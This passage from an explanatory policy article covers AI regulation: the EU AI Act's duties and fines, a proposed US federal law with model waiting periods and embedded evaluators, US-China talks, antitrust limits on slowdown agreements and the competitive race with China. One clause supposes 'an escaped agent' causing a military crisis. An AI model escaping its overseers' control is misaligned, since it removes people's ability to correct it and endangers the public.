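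The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also red-team the model and test it in other ways, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send regulators a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on sale.

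Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost a company much more than delaying a release by a few weeks. But the Act does not normally require the Commission's approval before release, and it offers much less control over a model that a company uses only internally.

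### Congress and talks with China

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws like SB 53 were no longer enough. His November essay outlines a federal law to replace the voluntary approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises its main requirements:

- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
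- independent tests, with a government agency able to block an unsafe model;
- evaluators embedded in each company;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further.

The waiting period would matter more as AI sped up its own development. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new generation of models takes 180 days to develop. A 60-day wait lengthens that by a third. If AI later cuts development to 20 days, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. But developers could use older models for research during the wait. Regulators would also have to decide which work counted as safety research and which models were new enough to trigger the wait.

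Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence. Neither plan is close to becoming law. Democrats won the November midterm elections, and *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that senators are discussing a dedicated AI committee. But Trump opposes broad restrictions, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

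Congress may also weaken state laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* recounts that in 2025, supporters of a federal ban on state AI regulation could not get even 50 votes in the Senate. Newer proposals offer some federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence in lawsuits. A weak federal law that replaced both state laws and liability would give developers less reason to test their systems than they have now.

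Talks with China have had even less effect on the pace of AI development. Axios reported that the two governments agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel might stop an escaped agent from causing a military crisis, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

| Measure | Binds every serious competitor? | Can outsiders check? | Does skipping vetting cost more than delay? | Limits speed? |
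|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | Nothing to check | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, within the access they get | Only through bad publicity | Not by themselves |
| White House Accord | No, six US companies | Partly, with no common standard | No | No |
| Perplexity limit | Nobody has adopted one | Partly | No penalty proposed | Yes, in pretraining |
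| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers within each state's reach | Partly, mostly through company reports | Rarely | No |
| SB 813, as introduced | No, voluntary | By private certifiers | Possibly, through lawsuits | No |
| EU AI Act | Those selling in the EU | Yes, regulators can demand evidence | It can | Only indirectly |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | US frontier developers | Yes | Yes, if an agency can block models | Yes |
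| US–China incident channel | No | Very little | No | No |

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Competition law is a serious obstacle to private agreements. America's Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise by leading companies to delay better products could look like one. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, refusing to accept the society's defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. European law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits meet strict conditions.

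This probably explains why Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Companies are much freer to agree on how to test models than on when to release them. A company may also delay its own model, as Anthropic has done, or join its rivals in asking for a law. Pachocki's common limit is riskier because developers would promise one another not to build something. Trump's signature on a voluntary accord does not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act, so they would need Congress to pass an exemption or impose the limit itself.

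### Would rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would favour companies that can afford many lawyers. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Karpf has the opposite worry, that the industry will end up regulating itself. Both fears are reasonable, because the companies with the most to gain from the rules also know the most about the technology.

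Anthropic proposes exempting small companies. The Decoder reports that its framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up like Argil would be exempt unless it grew enormously. The exemption answers most of the complaint about lawyers, but it does less for a well-funded challenger that is about to overtake the leaders, since a limit on progress could preserve their lead. A government could reduce this problem by setting the limit at a fixed level of capability, so that companies below it could keep catching up while those at the limit waited.

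### Who would take the lead instead?

Politicians most often object that restraint would help China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and repeated waits could use up all of it. He wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz supports the three bills Amodei favours. If the controls worked, they would allow more time for vetting. They would also give China more reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold it back, which would make the global agreement in Amodei's third step harder to reach.

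The loss would be smaller than the objection suggests if Chinese developers rely on following American advances, because they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. It would be greater if they can already advance the frontier on their own. Limits on new research would also hurt America's position less than limits on use, since companies and the government could keep using the models they already had.

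Developers outside the agreement pose a similar problem at home. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit. Those well behind the frontier could ignore it for a while without affecting the race. But once one of them released a model beyond the limit, anyone could download it, and the companies that had kept to the limit would have lost sales without stopping the capability from spreading. The limit would therefore have to apply to any developer approaching it, including those that never signed the agreement, and only governments can make them comply.
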